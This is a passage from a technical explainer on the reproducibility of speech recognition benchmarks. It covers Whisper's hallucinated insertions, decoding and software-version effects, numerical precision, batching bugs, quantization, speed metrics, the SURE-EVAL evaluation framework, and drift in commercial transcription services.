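Given these figures, "Whisper large-v2 on Dutch telephone speech" is too vague to specify an experiment, since a paper could accurately report anything from 24.9% to 39.8% under that description. A more precise description makes the score much easier to reproduce. CodeSpark-Tech reran large-v3 in faster-whisper on all 11,266 clips of the Dutch Common Voice test and scored it with the benchmark's official tool. According to its model card, *Vlotspraak Dutch ASR*, the result was 4.3%, the same as the published score. These clips were short, though, which left few choices about how to split them.

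### Invented text and the PennSound study

Whisper sometimes outputs fluent text that nobody said, especially in silences and after the recording has ended. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (Wright, Liberman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much one pair of options can change this. The researchers, from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, tested eight systems on nearly 10 hours of PennSound, an online archive of poetry readings and discussions. The sample had 100 clips, almost all from randomly chosen recordings, each with at least five minutes of speech. Trained annotators wrote the reference transcripts, and the team joined each one into a single segment so that timestamps would not affect the score.

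| System | WER |
|---|---|
| Rev AI | 9.0% |
| Whisper | 9.5% |
| Amazon | 9.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 10.2% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 10.9% |
| whisper.cpp | 10.9% |
| Google | 11.0% |
| IBM | 14.4% |

Whisper's score came from the large-v3-turbo checkpoint with two options switched on. One timestamps every word, and the other uses these times to skip silences where the program detects possible invented text. When Wright and colleagues ran the same checkpoint without the options, WER rose to 11.2% and the program wrote 1,601 tokens after the end of the audio, compared with none when the options were on. Insertions rose from 1.3% to 2.9% of the reference words, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in WER. At 11.2%, Whisper would have ranked seventh of eight instead of second.

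Without the options, Whisper's large-v3 had a WER of 15.4%, worse than the much smaller "small" model at 11.5%, again because of insertions. Wright and colleagues warn that repeated runs with the same settings generally give slightly different transcripts, with different invented text, so a single run is weak evidence about which checkpoint is better.

The C++ rewrite of Whisper, whisper.cpp, scored 1.4 points worse than OpenAI's program. The study does not separate the effect of the new code from the effect of its settings. Wright and colleagues consider the systems effectively equal for end users, apart from IBM's, which is slightly weaker. Someone searching an archive of poetry readings would probably notice a page of invented text sooner than a one-point difference in WER.

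### Why short and long tests rank systems differently

A short-form test gives every system clips that someone has already cut, usually around speech. A long-form test also measures how well the system finds the speech, cuts it and joins the results. The Whisper paper includes both kinds of test for two collections, and the comparison with two NVIDIA models shows how far the order can change:

| Model | CORAAL, clips | CORAAL, full interviews | TED-LIUM, clips | TED-LIUM, full talks |
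|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 14.2% | 19.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| NVIDIA Conformer CTC large | 13.5% | 25.1% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| NVIDIA Conformer Transducer XL | 19.9% | 38.9% | 4.3% | 5.3% |

On the CORAAL interviews, the CTC model is ahead of Whisper on clips but 5.5 points behind on full recordings. The two NVIDIA models are almost equal on TED clips, but on whole talks the transducer's WER is a third higher.

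Many models are trained on short clips and do badly on longer input. *Listen, Attend and Spell* reports that error rates rose with the length of the recording, mostly because the model left words out. If a program gives Whisper more than 30 seconds of unsplit audio, the excess may be dropped. The dysarthria study had this problem, and its results improved significantly once the researchers split long recordings before transcribing them.

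Long files also give a model more chances to invent text or get stuck in a loop. *Distil-Whisper* (2023) describes a smaller, faster version of Whisper that was slightly less accurate than the original on short clips but did better on long recordings, and it attributes the better results to fewer of these errors.

The recordings may also differ. On Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard, NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B is 1.81 points ahead of Whisper large-v3 on short clips and level with it on long recordings. However, the long-form track contains different datasets with more spontaneous speech, so the change in rank cannot be attributed to length alone.

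Whole recordings can also contain speech that is missing from the reference transcripts. The Dutch project's first runs had many insertions because the systems correctly transcribed such speech. The project then cut the files around the annotated speech, joining utterances no more than five seconds apart, as its *N-Best setup* explains. This made the scores more meaningful but removed part of the difficulty of a long-form test.

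### Best settings or identical settings

Comparisons can use the same settings for every system or the best settings for each. Peng and colleagues used the same settings, with a temperature of 0, a beam size of 1 and no retries, and recorded any setting a model lacked as not applicable. This keeps one team from gaining an advantage through a more elaborate search, and it makes runs easier to repeat. It is the right design for testing whether one model is better than another under the same simple procedure, and for comparing programs that run the same checkpoint. For example, *faster whisper* claims to run up to four times faster than OpenAI's code at the same accuracy, and its published timings use a beam size of 5 for both.

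However, the same decoding settings affect some models more than others. In the Whisper paper, replacing greedy decoding with beam search and temperature fallback lowered WER on telephone calls by 5.2 points for the smallest multilingual model and by only 1.2 for large-v2. Requiring greedy decoding therefore makes the gap between the two models look larger than it would be in careful use. It can also rule out a safeguard that the developers consider part of the system.

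Using each system's best settings measures what a skilled user could get from it, but those settings are hard to find fairly. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) reports an automatic search over seven Whisper settings for transcribing breast cancer team meetings. After 100 trials aimed at the lowest WER on altered audio, the search selected a beam size of 2 and a temperature of about 0.76, far from the usual starting value of 0. There is no reason to expect those values to suit other recordings. With so many trials, some settings will also look good by chance, so the final score has to come from recordings not used in the search. If only one system gets 100 trials, the comparison partly measures tuning effort.

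A buyer will usually learn more from comparing systems at their best settings, provided that every system gets the same amount of tuning on separate recordings. Paid services make this harder because they expose few settings and may already have tuned the rest. For open models, an evaluator can compare both default and tuned settings with little extra work. If a model leads only after tuning, a buyer who plans to run it with its defaults should not expect the same advantage.

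## Software versions, hardware and numerical precision

A checkpoint needs several layers of software to run, and these can differ even when the clips and decoding settings are the same. A toolkit such as NeMo or Transformers calls PyTorch, a library that does most of the arithmetic. PyTorch uses CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its graphics processors (GPUs), and CUDA needs a suitable driver. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) states that identical results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms, and that a CPU and a GPU may give different results even with identical random seeds.

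The large changes in WER documented so far come mostly from changed defaults, faulty batch handling, and heavy model compression. Rounding differences between machines are usually too small to matter in speech recognition.

### Dependencies and changed defaults

Each layer of the stack works only with certain versions of the layers next to it. An old training recipe may need a PyTorch release that does not support a new GPU. Upgrading PyTorch gets the GPU working, but the recipe may then call functions that the newer release has removed.

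Upgrading PyTorch can also stop older checkpoints from loading. Many of them use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* explains that version 2.6 made "weights only" the default mode of the library's loading function. This protects users from malicious files, but a checkpoint that contains Python objects besides weights may fail to load until the user approves those objects or switches the protection off.

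Version 5 of Transformers came out on 26 January 2026, the library's first major release in five years. According to the announcement, copied in OverCtrl's *release notes* (2026), it includes 1,200 code changes made since the previous minor release, and the developers removed many outdated functions. A script that still calls a removed function stops with an error.

Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library changed the default precision at which models load, and users may not notice because the change causes no error message. Earlier versions used 32 bits for each weight unless the user chose otherwise. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the current default is the precision specified in the model's settings file or, if none is specified there, the precision of the stored weights. The same script can therefore load the same checkpoint at 32 bits in version 4 and at 16 bits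 in version 5.

A more damaging case involved Whisper large-v3. In *Suddenly all my transcriptions are in English*, a discussion on Hugging Face, the maintainers traced unwanted English translations to two faults. Transformers gave priority to the wrong settings file, and large-v3's settings, unlike large-v2's, did not leave the language to automatic detection. The maintainers restored automatic detection followed by transcription, and made it the default for all Whisper models from Transformers version 4.38. Someone who tested only English would probably never have noticed the problem.

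The settings files of large-v3 changed several times under the same model name. A list of revisions kept by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, includes corrections to the maximum length, the suppressed tokens, and the settings for long recordings that limit the first timestamp and carry over text from the previous window. "Whisper large-v3" can therefore mean different systems depending on when someone downloaded it.

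Users can avoid this by requesting a specific revision by its commit hash, which identifies a single saved state of the files. Hugging Face recommends this for models that come with their own code, and it also works for settings files. A hash doesn't help if the owner moves or deletes the model, so an evaluator who expects to repeat a test should keep a copy.

### Why the order of additions matters

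Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which has a limited number of digits, and they round after every operation. The order of an addition can therefore change the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, demonstrate this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many AI models use. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078:

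(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 = 1.0 + 0.0027, which rounds to 1.0

In the second line, the program rounds off the last digits of 1.0016 before it adds 0.0027. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same result here, because the steps between representable numbers are 65,536 times smaller. Higher precision doesn't remove the problem completely, since adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders gives slightly different sums even at 32 bits.

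A speech model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a GPU splits each list among many cores. How it splits the list can depend on the GPU model, the library version and the batch size (the number of recordings processed together). *Reproducibility* also warns that PyTorch's implementations of attention, a central operation in most current speech models, add numbers in different orders and may not give identical results.

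These differences affect the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a language model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another run on the same question. Greedy decoding therefore picks a different word in each run, and the model then predicts every later token from different preceding text.

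Changes in hardware and batch size can greatly affect the scores of language models that reason at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on two types of GPU, using two or four GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. In bfloat16, one model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, compared with zero at 32 bits.

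Speech recognition should be far less sensitive than that model, which wrote thousands of tokens per answer, so an early change could alter everything after it. A typical Whisper transcript of a LibriSpeech clip has about 20 tokens, and the audio leaves little doubt about most of them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper-Flash*, ran Whisper large-v3 at 16 bits on 512 clips, with and without a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays it. The outputs differed only in two sentence-final punctuation marks, where two tokens had tied, and the normalized WER was identical. The Dutch benchmark's test of numerical precision also suggests a small effect, with a maximum difference of 0.3 points.

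A GPU can give the same output on every run. *Reproducibility* lists PyTorch's attention implementations as deterministic during inference and reports random variation mainly in training. Other operations can vary. For example, PyTorch can time several convolution algorithms and use the fastest, which may differ from run to run. Users can turn this off and require deterministic algorithms, which usually makes the model slower, but different GPUs may still produce different results.

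For a single run without random sampling, Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic. As a compromise, they suggest storing weights in 16 bits to save memory and calculating in 32. For most WER comparisons, 32-bit arithmetic is probably unnecessary, but it is an easy way to check whether rounding explains a small discrepancy.

### Padding, batching and audio features

If changing the batch size changes WER by more than a few tenths of a point, the cause is more likely to be a bug or a shortcut in the code than rounding. Recordings in a batch must have equal length, so the program pads the shorter ones with zeros. The model has to ignore this padding, and a program that handles it badly can produce text where there is no audio.

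*Learnable Pulse Accumulation for On-Device Speech Recognition* (2026) reports such a fault in its early experiments. The model transcribed padding as words, which raised the baseline WER on a LibriSpeech development set from 3.34% to 12.67%. After the correction, the baseline scored 3.37% on LibriSpeech clean, in line with the published 3.4%. Without a published score, the researchers might have attributed the errors to the model.

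*Reading the Registers of Honorius III without Manual Line Transcription* (2026), a study of handwriting recognition, clearly separates the effect of padding from that of rounding. Researchers transcribed 2,004 lines of medieval manuscript in batches of different sizes, and the transcriptions of up to 810 lines changed because some layers of the network also processed the padding. After they masked the padding in every layer, without retraining, at most eight transcriptions changed, which the study attributes to floating-point noise.

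OpenAI's program for Whisper fills any clip shorter than the model's 30-second window with zeros. Leaving out this padding would save computing time, but Whisper needs it because the model uses markers for each position in the window. *Moonshine* (2024) tested the effect of removing the padding with Whisper's smallest English model on LibriSpeech clean. WER was 5.21% with the normal padding. Without padding, it was 18.45% when the program used the last part of the position markers and 107.38% when it used the first part.

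Batching can cause errors in some models that skip audio frames. NVIDIA's TDT models predict each token together with the number of frames to skip before the next one. *Efficient Sequence Transduction by Jointly Predicting Tokens and Durations* (2023) describes a batch of four recordings with predicted skips of 3, 4, 3 and 6 frames. To keep the batch together, a program can move all four forward by 3, but the recordings that should have moved farther may then repeat a token. This shortcut greatly increased insertions until the researchers changed the training method. *Multi-blank Transducers for Speech Recognition* (2022) uses a similar shortcut and reports slight differences in WER between batch sizes.

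Speech recognition software first converts audio into features that describe how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Zhou and colleagues found that faster-whisper calculates these features differently from the original Whisper code. On 192 clips, faster-whisper had a WER of 2.39% at batch sizes of 32 and 64 and 2.87% at 96, compared with 2.20% for their own program running the same checkpoint. When they gave faster-whisper the original Whisper features, the number of clips that the two programs transcribed differently fell from 20 to 1 at the two smaller batch sizes and from 22 to 3 at the largest. WER at a batch size of 96 was still 2.66%, so a few badly transcribed clips probably account for most of the gap at that size.

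### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, with fewer bits. This makes the model smaller and often faster, but discards some information. Estimates of how much accuracy is lost vary between studies, partly because the methods and test recordings differ.

Andreyev (2025), in *Quantization for OpenAI's Whisper Models*, tested whisper.cpp at 4, 5 and 8 bits on LibriSpeech. Quantization reduced the model's size by 45% and its delay by 19% without reducing accuracy. *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025) also reports only a small loss for 8-bit models when the program sets the rounding scale while running (dynamic quantization). Using 3-bit weights raised error rates. Fixing the scale in advance (static quantization) made 8-bit accuracy much worse, so "8-bit" alone is not enough to identify a quantized model.

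Clean audiobooks can also hide most of the cost. Mahendrakar (2026), in *Earlybird*, describes a small English model for live transcription. Its 4-bit version has a higher WER than the full-precision one on all eight test sets taken from the Open ASR Leaderboard:

| Test set | Full precision | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| LibriSpeech other | 12.0% | 14.2% |
| TED-LIUM | 5.6% | 6.1% |
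| VoxPopuli | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| GigaSpeech | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| SPGISpeech | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Earnings22 | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| AMI | 19.4% | 21.8% |
| Average | 11.4% | 12.6% |

The 4-bit version's WER is 0.3 points higher on LibriSpeech clean and 2.4 points higher on AMI's meetings. These figures come from about 200 clips per set, except for TED-LIUM, but the full sets gave a similar average difference of 1.0 point. Very small samples can be misleading. On 67 LibriSpeech clean clips, the 4-bit version appeared better, with a WER of 1.7% against 2.3%.

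The program that runs a quantized model may also differ in other ways. Mahendrakar measured an average WER of 14.4% for Moonshine Tiny, a competing model, in its official quantized program, compared with 12.0% for its full-precision leaderboard entry. Quantization may explain much of the 2.4-point gap, but the official program is also built for live transcription, and the two tests used different numbers of clips. An 8-bit version of Whisper large-v3 for Arm processors, described in Hugging Face's *whisper large v3 int8 litert*, always uses greedy decoding and stops after 128 tokens. Any of these changes could make its score differ from another large-v3 score.

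### Speed and RTFx

Speed is even more dependent on the environment than accuracy. The Open ASR Leaderboard reports it as the inverse real-time factor (RTFx):

RTFx = total duration of the audio / transcription time

A system that transcribes an hour of audio in 10 seconds has an RTFx of 360. Some studies instead report the real-time factor (RTF), which is the inverse of RTFx. *Quantizing Whisper-small* reports an RTF of 0.077 on a CPU for the 8-bit Whisper-small, equivalent to an RTFx of 13, and an RTF of 0.121 for the unquantized model, equivalent to an RTFx of about 8.

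Srivastav and colleagues measured all the open models on an NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, driver 560.28.03 and CUDA 12.6. They used a batch size of 64 and reduced it to 48, 32, 16 or less when a model ran out of memory. They warn that the absolute figures may not carry over to other hardware. On the A100, Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 had an RTFx of 3,390 on short English clips and Whisper large-v3 had 146. At those speeds, 1,000 hours of audio would take Parakeet about 18 minutes and Whisper about 7 hours.

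The order of the models could change on another machine too. A model that has to use smaller batches on the A100 may speed up on a GPU with more memory, while one that already fits at 64 gains nothing from the extra space. Recording length can change the order even on the same GPU:

| Model | RTFx, short clips | RTFx, long recordings |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 3,330 | 1,000 |
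| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 2,730 | 2,790 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 525 | 418 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 418 | 16.1 |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 146 | 68.6 |

Canary Qwen is nearly three times as fast as Whisper on short clips, but Whisper is more than four times as fast as Canary Qwen on long recordings. Anyone who used the short-form column to choose the faster model for transcribing hour-long meetings would pick the wrong one.

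The choice of program matters as much as the choice of model. Zhou and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on one H100 GPU with the same 64 clips, and measured these RTFx values from audio input to finished text:

| Program | Batch size 1 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 19.3 | 63.7 |
| faster-whisper | 38.3 | 139.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues' optimized program | 51.9 | 231.4 |
| The same with Whisper-Flash | 151.7 | 450.8 |

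Whisper-Flash is a small helper model that predicts the next eight tokens, which Whisper then checks all at once. Whisper keeps the predicted tokens up to the first one that differs from its own choice, so the text stays the same. In every run, the output matched that of normal greedy decoding on all 5,559 LibriSpeech test clips.

Other methods give up some accuracy for speed. Zhou and colleagues also tested Whisper-Medusa, an earlier method that guesses several tokens at once. With its official rule for accepting guesses, it made Whisper large-v2 1.30 to 1.45 times as fast but raised WER from 2.90% to between 3.79% and 5.80%. Under a stricter rule, one version kept WER at 2.90% and ran 1.20 times as fast. An RTFx is therefore informative only when reported with the WER from the same run.

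RTFx also doesn't measure how long a user waits for each word. Batching 64 recordings uses a GPU efficiently, but someone watching live captions has only one recording. Mahendrakar measures when the correct word appears relative to the moment the speaker finishes it. On LibriSpeech clean, the median was 270 milliseconds after the end of the word for Moonshine Tiny and 90 milliseconds before it for Earlybird, which guesses words from their first sounds. These figures exclude processing time, which would add to the delay on a slow device.

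### The MLPerf Whisper test

The Open ASR Leaderboard tests different models on the same hardware. The speech test in MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead uses one model, Whisper large-v3, and hardware companies submit results for their own machines. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that the test has versions for data centers and for smaller devices.

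MLCommons combined the two LibriSpeech development sets and joined clips from the same source recordings into pieces of just under 30 seconds. Whisper does the same amount of encoding for a 5-second clip as for a 30-second one, so the longer pieces waste less computing time. MLCommons measures speed in output tokens per second.

MLCommons also publishes a reference implementation, a complete program that shows how to run the test. It uses bfloat16 and gets 97.9329% of the words right. Companies may quantize and optimize the model, but their word accuracy must be at least 99% of the reference, or 96.95%. If word accuracy is 100% minus WER, this allows WER to rise from about 2.07% to 3.05%, an increase of nearly half. The limit prevents a company from winning with a severely degraded model, but a passing submission may still be less accurate than the original. The permitted loss is larger than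 the gap between first and tenth place on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026.

Supermicro, a server maker, announced a leading result of more than 50,562 "samples per second" in version 6.0 of this test, on a machine with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. The number almost certainly refers to tokens, because if each sample were a piece of almost 30 seconds, the machine would transcribe about 1.5 million seconds of audio per second. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Whisper wrote about 3.4 tokens per second of audio, which would put Supermicro's RTFx at very roughly 15,000 for the whole machine.

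### Containers

The usual way to preserve a working environment is a container, which packages a program with its libraries and supporting files. Docker is the best-known tool for making one. The SpeechColab Leaderboard requires a container for every system. Du and colleagues explain that each container includes a program that accepts a list of audio files, through the same interface for open models and commercial services. Users can download a system by its identifier and run it on a chosen test set with one command, without installing the toolkit.

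Running each toolkit in its own container solves most version conflicts. One container can hold a 2021 version of PyTorch while another on the same machine has the current one, and a later change to a default in Transformers affects neither. This works best if the container also includes the checkpoint and settings files, because results can still change if the program downloads the latest version each time it starts.

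A container doesn't include the GPU or its driver. An old container may fail on a new GPU because its CUDA version doesn't support that chip. If it does run, the new GPU may add numbers in a different order, and the speed will differ. Putting restricted test recordings in a container also doesn't give anyone the right to share them.

For a commercial service, a container preserves only the program that uploads the audio and receives the text, so the provider can still replace the model. Under SpeechColab's rule, testers start open and commercial systems the same way, but they can keep only the open systems unchanged.

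### SURE-EVAL

Someone still has to build a working environment before a container can preserve it. SURE-EVAL, released in September 2026, uses AI agents for this work and keeps a record of everything that could affect the score. Peng and colleagues divide the record into an execution contract and a scoring contract:

| Contract | Contents |
|---|---|
| Execution | Model and checkpoint revision (*M*), software environment (*R*), hardware (*H*), precision and quantization (*Q*), decoding and other run settings (*Π*) |
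| Scoring | Test data (*D*), rule for extracting the text from the output (*O*), text normalization (*K*), metric and averaging (*E*) |

They write the score *s* as a chain of operations:

*s* = *E*(*K*(*O*(Predict(*M*, *R*, *H*, *Q*, *Π*, *D*))))

The program runs the model on the test data, extracts the text from the output, normalizes it and calculates the metric. Changing any of the nine elements creates a new result with its own record, even if the model and metric keep the same names. The record contains exact versions instead of labels such as "latest", so a later update to a normalizer cannot silently change what an old score means.

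One agent reads the model's documentation and code, installs it, and writes a common interface for it. The installation must pass four checks in order: the software loads, the weights load, the model processes a small sample, and the output has the required format. Another agent then selects the data, settings and scoring method and locks them before the full run. Programs that don't use AI do the scoring. The agents may choose among existing normalization rules but may not write new ones during a test.

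Peng and colleagues tested the installation step on 18 public speech releases: eight speech recognizers, one general audio model, six speech synthesizers, and three systems for voice conversion or for identifying who is speaking. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, installed 12 of them at the first attempt on its own. With SURE-EVAL's structured workflow, it installed all 18.

Two of the six failures involved speech recognizers, Parakeet RNNT 1.1B and Whisper large-v3-turbo. Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to causes such as special software requirements, unusual checkpoint layouts and outputs that needed conversion. A capable coding agent failed even with a model as widely used as Whisper large-v3-turbo, which suggests that published weights and instructions often leave a lot of work to the user.

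If the two methods were equally reliable, all six differences would favor the same method only about 3% of the time. The evidence is still limited, because each method had one try per release and AI agents can behave differently on a second try. The test also shows only that the models ran and returned usable output, not that they matched their published accuracy.

SURE-EVAL includes one comparison with published scores, but it concerns speech synthesis. For three synthesizers, Peng and colleagues compared the error rates in the original papers with those from their own procedure and found differences of 0.02 to 0.52 percentage points. In English, all three synthesizers scored better under SURE-EVAL, while in Chinese one scored slightly better and two slightly worse. These error rates come from running a speech recognizer on the synthetic speech, so they depend on the synthesizer, the recognizer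 and the scoring rules together. The differences therefore cannot be used to estimate how far published speech recognition scores are off, and the paper gives no corresponding comparison for the recognizers it tested.

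## Commercial services: hidden configurations and changing models

Testers can't produce a full execution record like SURE-EVAL's for a commercial API, because they know only what they sent and what came back. Two testers who both report "default settings" may have measured different things, because they called the service differently or because it changed between their tests.

### What a tester cannot see

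A transcription service can include more than a speech recognition model. The provider may convert the audio, remove noise, cut out silence, run the model, and then have a language model correct the text or add punctuation. It may also send requests to different models depending on the language, the length of the recording or how busy its servers are. Customers see only the final transcript, which doesn't show which steps took place or which one caused an error.

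This limit affected the dictation study *Beyond Word Error Rate*. Its researchers, who work for a dictation software company, streamed 106 scripted English messages to two open models they ran themselves and to nine commercial services. One person read all the messages, 16 of them in a whisper. The open model Qwen3-ASR left out 32% of the whispered words, while Zoom's service and two AssemblyAI models left out 26 to 28%.

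The researchers traced Qwen3-ASR's missing words to a speech detector on their own server, which was discarding whispers. A more lenient setting lowered the share of missing words to 5.7%. With the commercial services, they could change only the settings that the providers offer. With AssemblyAI's end-of-speech detection turned off, the newer model's share fell from 25.7% to 22.7%. Making Zoom wait for 5 seconds of silence instead of 0.6 before ending a passage lowered its share from 27.6% to 21.2%. The recognition model, or a speech detector that customers can't adjust, may have dropped the other missing words.

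Good results from commercial services are just as hard to explain. In March 2026, ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI, Speechmatics and Rev AI held the first four places in the Open ASR Leaderboard's long-form ranking, with WERs of 7.32% to 9.54%, compared with 9.73% for the best open model. Srivastav and colleagues write that the exact reasons are unknown but suggest the providers may have trained their models on speech similar to the test data. Better splitting of long audio is another possibility. With an open model, a researcher could change the splitting method and measure the difference.

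Sometimes even the model's identity is uncertain. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) lists OpenAI's whisper-1 service as Whisper large-v3. According to *Beyond Word Error Rate*, OpenAI doesn't say which version the service runs, and described the model as large-v2 when it launched the service in 2023. OpenAI also has a streaming service, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, so "OpenAI's Whisper API" could refer to either service. On 20 Hindi clips, whisper-1 had a WER of 36.0% and the streaming service 11.8%, but on English recorded in a quiet room, whisper-1 was better, at 5.5% against 8.2%.

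### Options that change the score

The options that customers can see also have large effects. These are the main ones for six of the live services in the dictation study:

| Service | Model name | Language setting | Options that can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | universal-3-6-pro | One or more languages | Formatting, end-of-turn detection |
| Deepgram | nova-3 | One language or "multi" | Punctuation, smart formatting, custom vocabulary |
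| ElevenLabs | scribe_v2_realtime | One main language plus others | Removal of fillers and repetitions, when the text becomes final |
| Google Gemini | gemini-3.5-transcribe-live | One or more languages | Verbatim or "smart" mode |
| OpenAI | gpt-live-transcribe | One or more languages | Delay |
| Zoom | Zoom Scribe | One language per session | Text clean-up, length of silence that ends a passage |

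Default settings differ between services. Gemini and ElevenLabs transcribe every word, including fillers and false starts, unless the customer asks for cleaner text. For Deepgram, the researchers had to switch on punctuation and smart formatting. They ran Zoom with the settings from its sample app and turned text clean-up off. OpenAI's delay option has no documented default.

Clean-up has the largest effect on the English scores. The researchers compared each transcript with the script, which is what the speaker meant to say, and with a corrected version that includes the repetitions and self-corrections the speaker actually made:

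| Service and mode | WER against the script | WER against the spoken words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, verbatim (default) | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini, smart | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| ElevenLabs, verbatim (default) | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| ElevenLabs, clean-up on | 5.1% | 4.5% |

Gemini's better mode, like Rev's, depends on the reference, although the difference between Gemini's modes is small enough to be chance when they are scored against the spoken words. The clean-up option improved ElevenLabs' scores on both references because the speaker never said most of the extra words in its verbatim transcripts. On 20 clips of Saudi Arabic, however, the same option raised ElevenLabs' WER from 34.8% to 66.0%.

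Language settings with similar names can work differently, with a single-language setting acting as a filter in some services and as a hint in others. In one test, English clips were joined with clips in other languages to make 100 recordings, and a language counted as lost if the transcript contained less than 20% of its words. With only English selected, Gemini lost one of the two languages in 93 recordings and Deepgram in 99. With both languages selected, the numbers fell to 50 and 40. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe lost a language in 7 recordings with English selected and 6 with both. The recordings switch speakers as well as languages, so results might differ for natural conversation. Regional codes, such as one for Egyptian instead of general Arabic, hardly mattered. Deepgram returned the same transcript for 78 of 80 clips.

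Providers often sell live and file transcription separately, and scores from one may not apply to the other. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) directs customers to one model for uploaded files and another for live audio. Google offers Chirp 3 for live audio, short requests and large batches, according to Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text release notes*. A live service has to produce text before all the audio has arrived, and the customer may be able to choose how long it waits. Changing the delay of GPT-Live-Transcribe from "low" to "minimal" raised WER from 7.4% to 9.3% on quiet English and from 14.0% to 20.6% on Hindi. The final text still arrived about three quarters of a second after the speaker stopped.

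Most providers also let customers supply words to listen for. OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* lists free-text context and keyword hints among the model's inputs, and Google has a similar feature called speech adaptation. These options can matter a lot to a customer but barely change WER. Without its custom vocabulary option, Deepgram transcribed 81.4% of the words in names correctly, compared with 91.1% of other words. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words in the test, so the gap adds about 0.2 points to the WER. A test of this option needs a word list that a customer would have had in advance, not one copied from the reference transcripts.

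A list of the settings sent to a service does not fully describe what the service did. The researchers told ElevenLabs to finalize the text once, at the end of each recording, but on longer ones its server finalized the first 36 seconds on its own.

### Evidence that services change

The best evidence of changes over time comes from a Stanford group that sent the same data to commercial AI services in successive years. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) tested speech, sentiment and facial emotion services in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell 7 points on a set of 30,000 spoken digits, partly because it had begun to transcribe "four" as "five".

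Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, added a third year and published the predictions. The speech part of their dataset covers Google, Microsoft and IBM. These are the accuracies on two sets of spoken digits, AudioMNIST and the smaller DIGIT, whose speakers have US, French and German accents:

| Service and test set | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, AudioMNIST | 98.3% | 91.2% | 98.5% |
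| Google, AudioMNIST | 88.5% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| Microsoft, AudioMNIST | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| IBM, DIGIT | 74.7% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Google, DIGIT | 30.1% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| Microsoft, DIGIT | 82.7% | 81.1% | 78.3% |

On AudioMNIST, IBM was more accurate than Google in 2020, less accurate in 2021 and more accurate again in 2022. A buyer who relied on the previous year's comparison would have chosen the less accurate service in both 2021 and 2022. The providers' prices for speech recognition did not change during these years, so customers could not have detected the changes in accuracy from their bills.

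Accuracy alone understates how much the output changed. Chen and colleagues also measured the prediction overlap, the share of recordings for which a service gave the same answer at two dates:

PO(*t*₁, *t*₂) = (number of recordings with the same answer at *t*₁ and *t*₂) / (number of recordings)

For IBM on DIGIT, the overlap between 2020 and 2021 was 79.4%, so 412 of the 2,000 answers changed. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, or 66 recordings. As many as 173 recordings that the service had recognized correctly in 2020 could have been wrong in 2021, offset in the accuracy score by a larger number of corrections. Confidence scores also changed. Microsoft's average confidence on DIGIT rose by 31.7% from 2020 to 2021 while its accuracy fell slightly. A company that sends low-confidence transcripts to a human checker would have caught fewer errors after this change unless it also raised its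 threshold.

These results are limited evidence about transcription, because isolated digits are an unusual task for a service built to transcribe sentences, as Google's 30.1% suggests, and the size of the changes can't be converted into WER on ordinary speech. The data may also contain some noise. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reused HAPI but left out one of its speech sets because it contained duplicate recording IDs with different answers from the same provider in the same period. Either the recordings were mislabeled or the service gave varying answers to the same audio. Sending the recordings twice on one day would separate random variation from an update.

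Comparable measurements of current services are scarce. The dictation study ran the same 42 clips twice, a week apart, in the fall of 2026. Gemini returned identical text both times, and the WER of Meta's service rose from 16.5% to 16.7%. This is evidence that a test spread over several days can be consistent, but a week is too short to show how often providers update their models.

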